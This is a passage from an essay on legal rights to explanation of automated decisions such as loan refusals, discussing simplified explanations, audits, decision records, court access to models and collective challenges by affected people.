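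Other critics doubt that better tools would solve the problem. *An Uninterpretable Right* describes rights to explanation as a "reassuring but ultimately misleading" response to the mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. Babic and Cohen (2023) call explainable AI "fool's gold" and argue that it is better to openly face any accuracy lost by using an interpretable model.

### Can a simplified explanation be enough?

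An explanation can leave things out and still be true. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out this argument using the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The formula leaves out the size of the molecules and the forces between them, but it still helps people understand how gases behave. By analogy, a short account of a model with millions of parameters could be a real explanation.

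The analogy works only if someone has checked the simplification. Scientists know when the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, such as at very high pressure, but a refused applicant rarely knows when a feature attribution does, and often the lender doesn't either.

Another reply is that people are black boxes too. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* discusses the argument that nobody knows in detail how a judge's brain reaches a decision, so the law should demand no more of a machine than the reasons it demands of people. This is a fair objection to asking for a complete causal account. But the losing side in court can check a judge's reasons against the evidence and appeal. If a company keeps both the data and the model secret, its customer can't check the reasons for a decision in the same way.

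The law also requires less than many computer scientists assume. European data protection guidance, quoted by Bordt and colleagues, tells companies to find "simple ways" to describe the rationale or criteria behind a decision, but does not necessarily require them to disclose the full algorithm. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that a legal explanation may be written for an average patient or customer rather than tailored to each recipient, and may cover more than causes.

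An explanation can be legally sufficient without describing the whole model, as long as it lets the person affected act. Someone who wants to contest a bank's decision needs to know about any factor she might dispute, so if the decision relied on her postcode, the bank can't leave that out just to keep the letter short.

Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues work at the innovation lab of Europol, the EU's police agency. In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, they accept that no current explanation method is guaranteed to reflect fully how a model works, but they still consider these methods the most promising way to bridge the gap between people and AI, once users have learned more about AI. That may be reasonable for an officer deciding what to investigate next, but it is a weaker argument for using such an explanation as evidence against someone.

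### What audits, records and courts can add

An audit can reveal a pattern that no single explanation would show. Suppose a regulator has the bank lend to 200 people it would normally have refused, all with features close to the applicant's, and 170 of them repay (85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 80 to 90). The model's estimate of 0.62 is therefore too low for people like her, and refusing her was wrong by the bank's own threshold of 0.7, even without proof that she would have repaid.

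The same result from a small audit would be weak evidence. If 17 out of 20 people repaid, the interval would run from about 62 to 97 percent, which includes the threshold. An audit could also find that a model is accurate overall but miss a fault that affects only a few unusual applicants. Auditing the model also won't reveal that the bank recorded one person's payment wrongly.

Records of individual decisions can fill that gap. A useful record includes the data the system used, the version of the model, the score, the threshold and what any human reviewer did. With a saved copy of the model, an expert can reproduce the refusal and then rerun the model with the correct data. Without that copy, a bank that has since updated its system may explain what the new model would have done. Storing the explanation at the time of the decision also makes it harder for the bank to choose a more convenient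 one after a complaint. But even a complete record may show only that the bank applied its rule correctly, even if the rule itself was bad.

A court can order a company to hand over evidence that the company would never put in a letter. In the Idaho and Arkansas cases described earlier, access to the formula or software revealed unreliable data and programming mistakes that the people affected could not have found from their notices. A court can also let an independent expert examine a trade secret without making it public. Metikoš and van Domselaar connect explanation in court with the rights to a reasoned judgment and to adversarial proceedings, in which each side can answer the evidence against it. These rights matter even more when the court itself uses AI. Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function* that opaque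 systems can stop people from contesting vital evidence.

Challenging a decision takes time and money. An expert's fee could easily exceed the value of a small loan, and CK spent years in court over a phone contract worth €10 a month. Another obstacle is that many of the strongest duties to keep documents are owed to regulators or business customers. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that the AI Act mainly regulates the organisations that supply and use AI systems and gives end users little role. A bank may therefore hold extensive records on its model that a refused applicant has no right to read.

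People can share some of the work of a challenge. Bordt and colleagues mention that individuals could pool the decisions and explanations they have received, which would give them a limited version of an examiner's access. A consumer group with 500 refusal letters could check whether similar people in different postcodes got different results, and then ask a regulator to investigate. The applicant whose file wrongly records a missed payment would still have to find that mistake herself.
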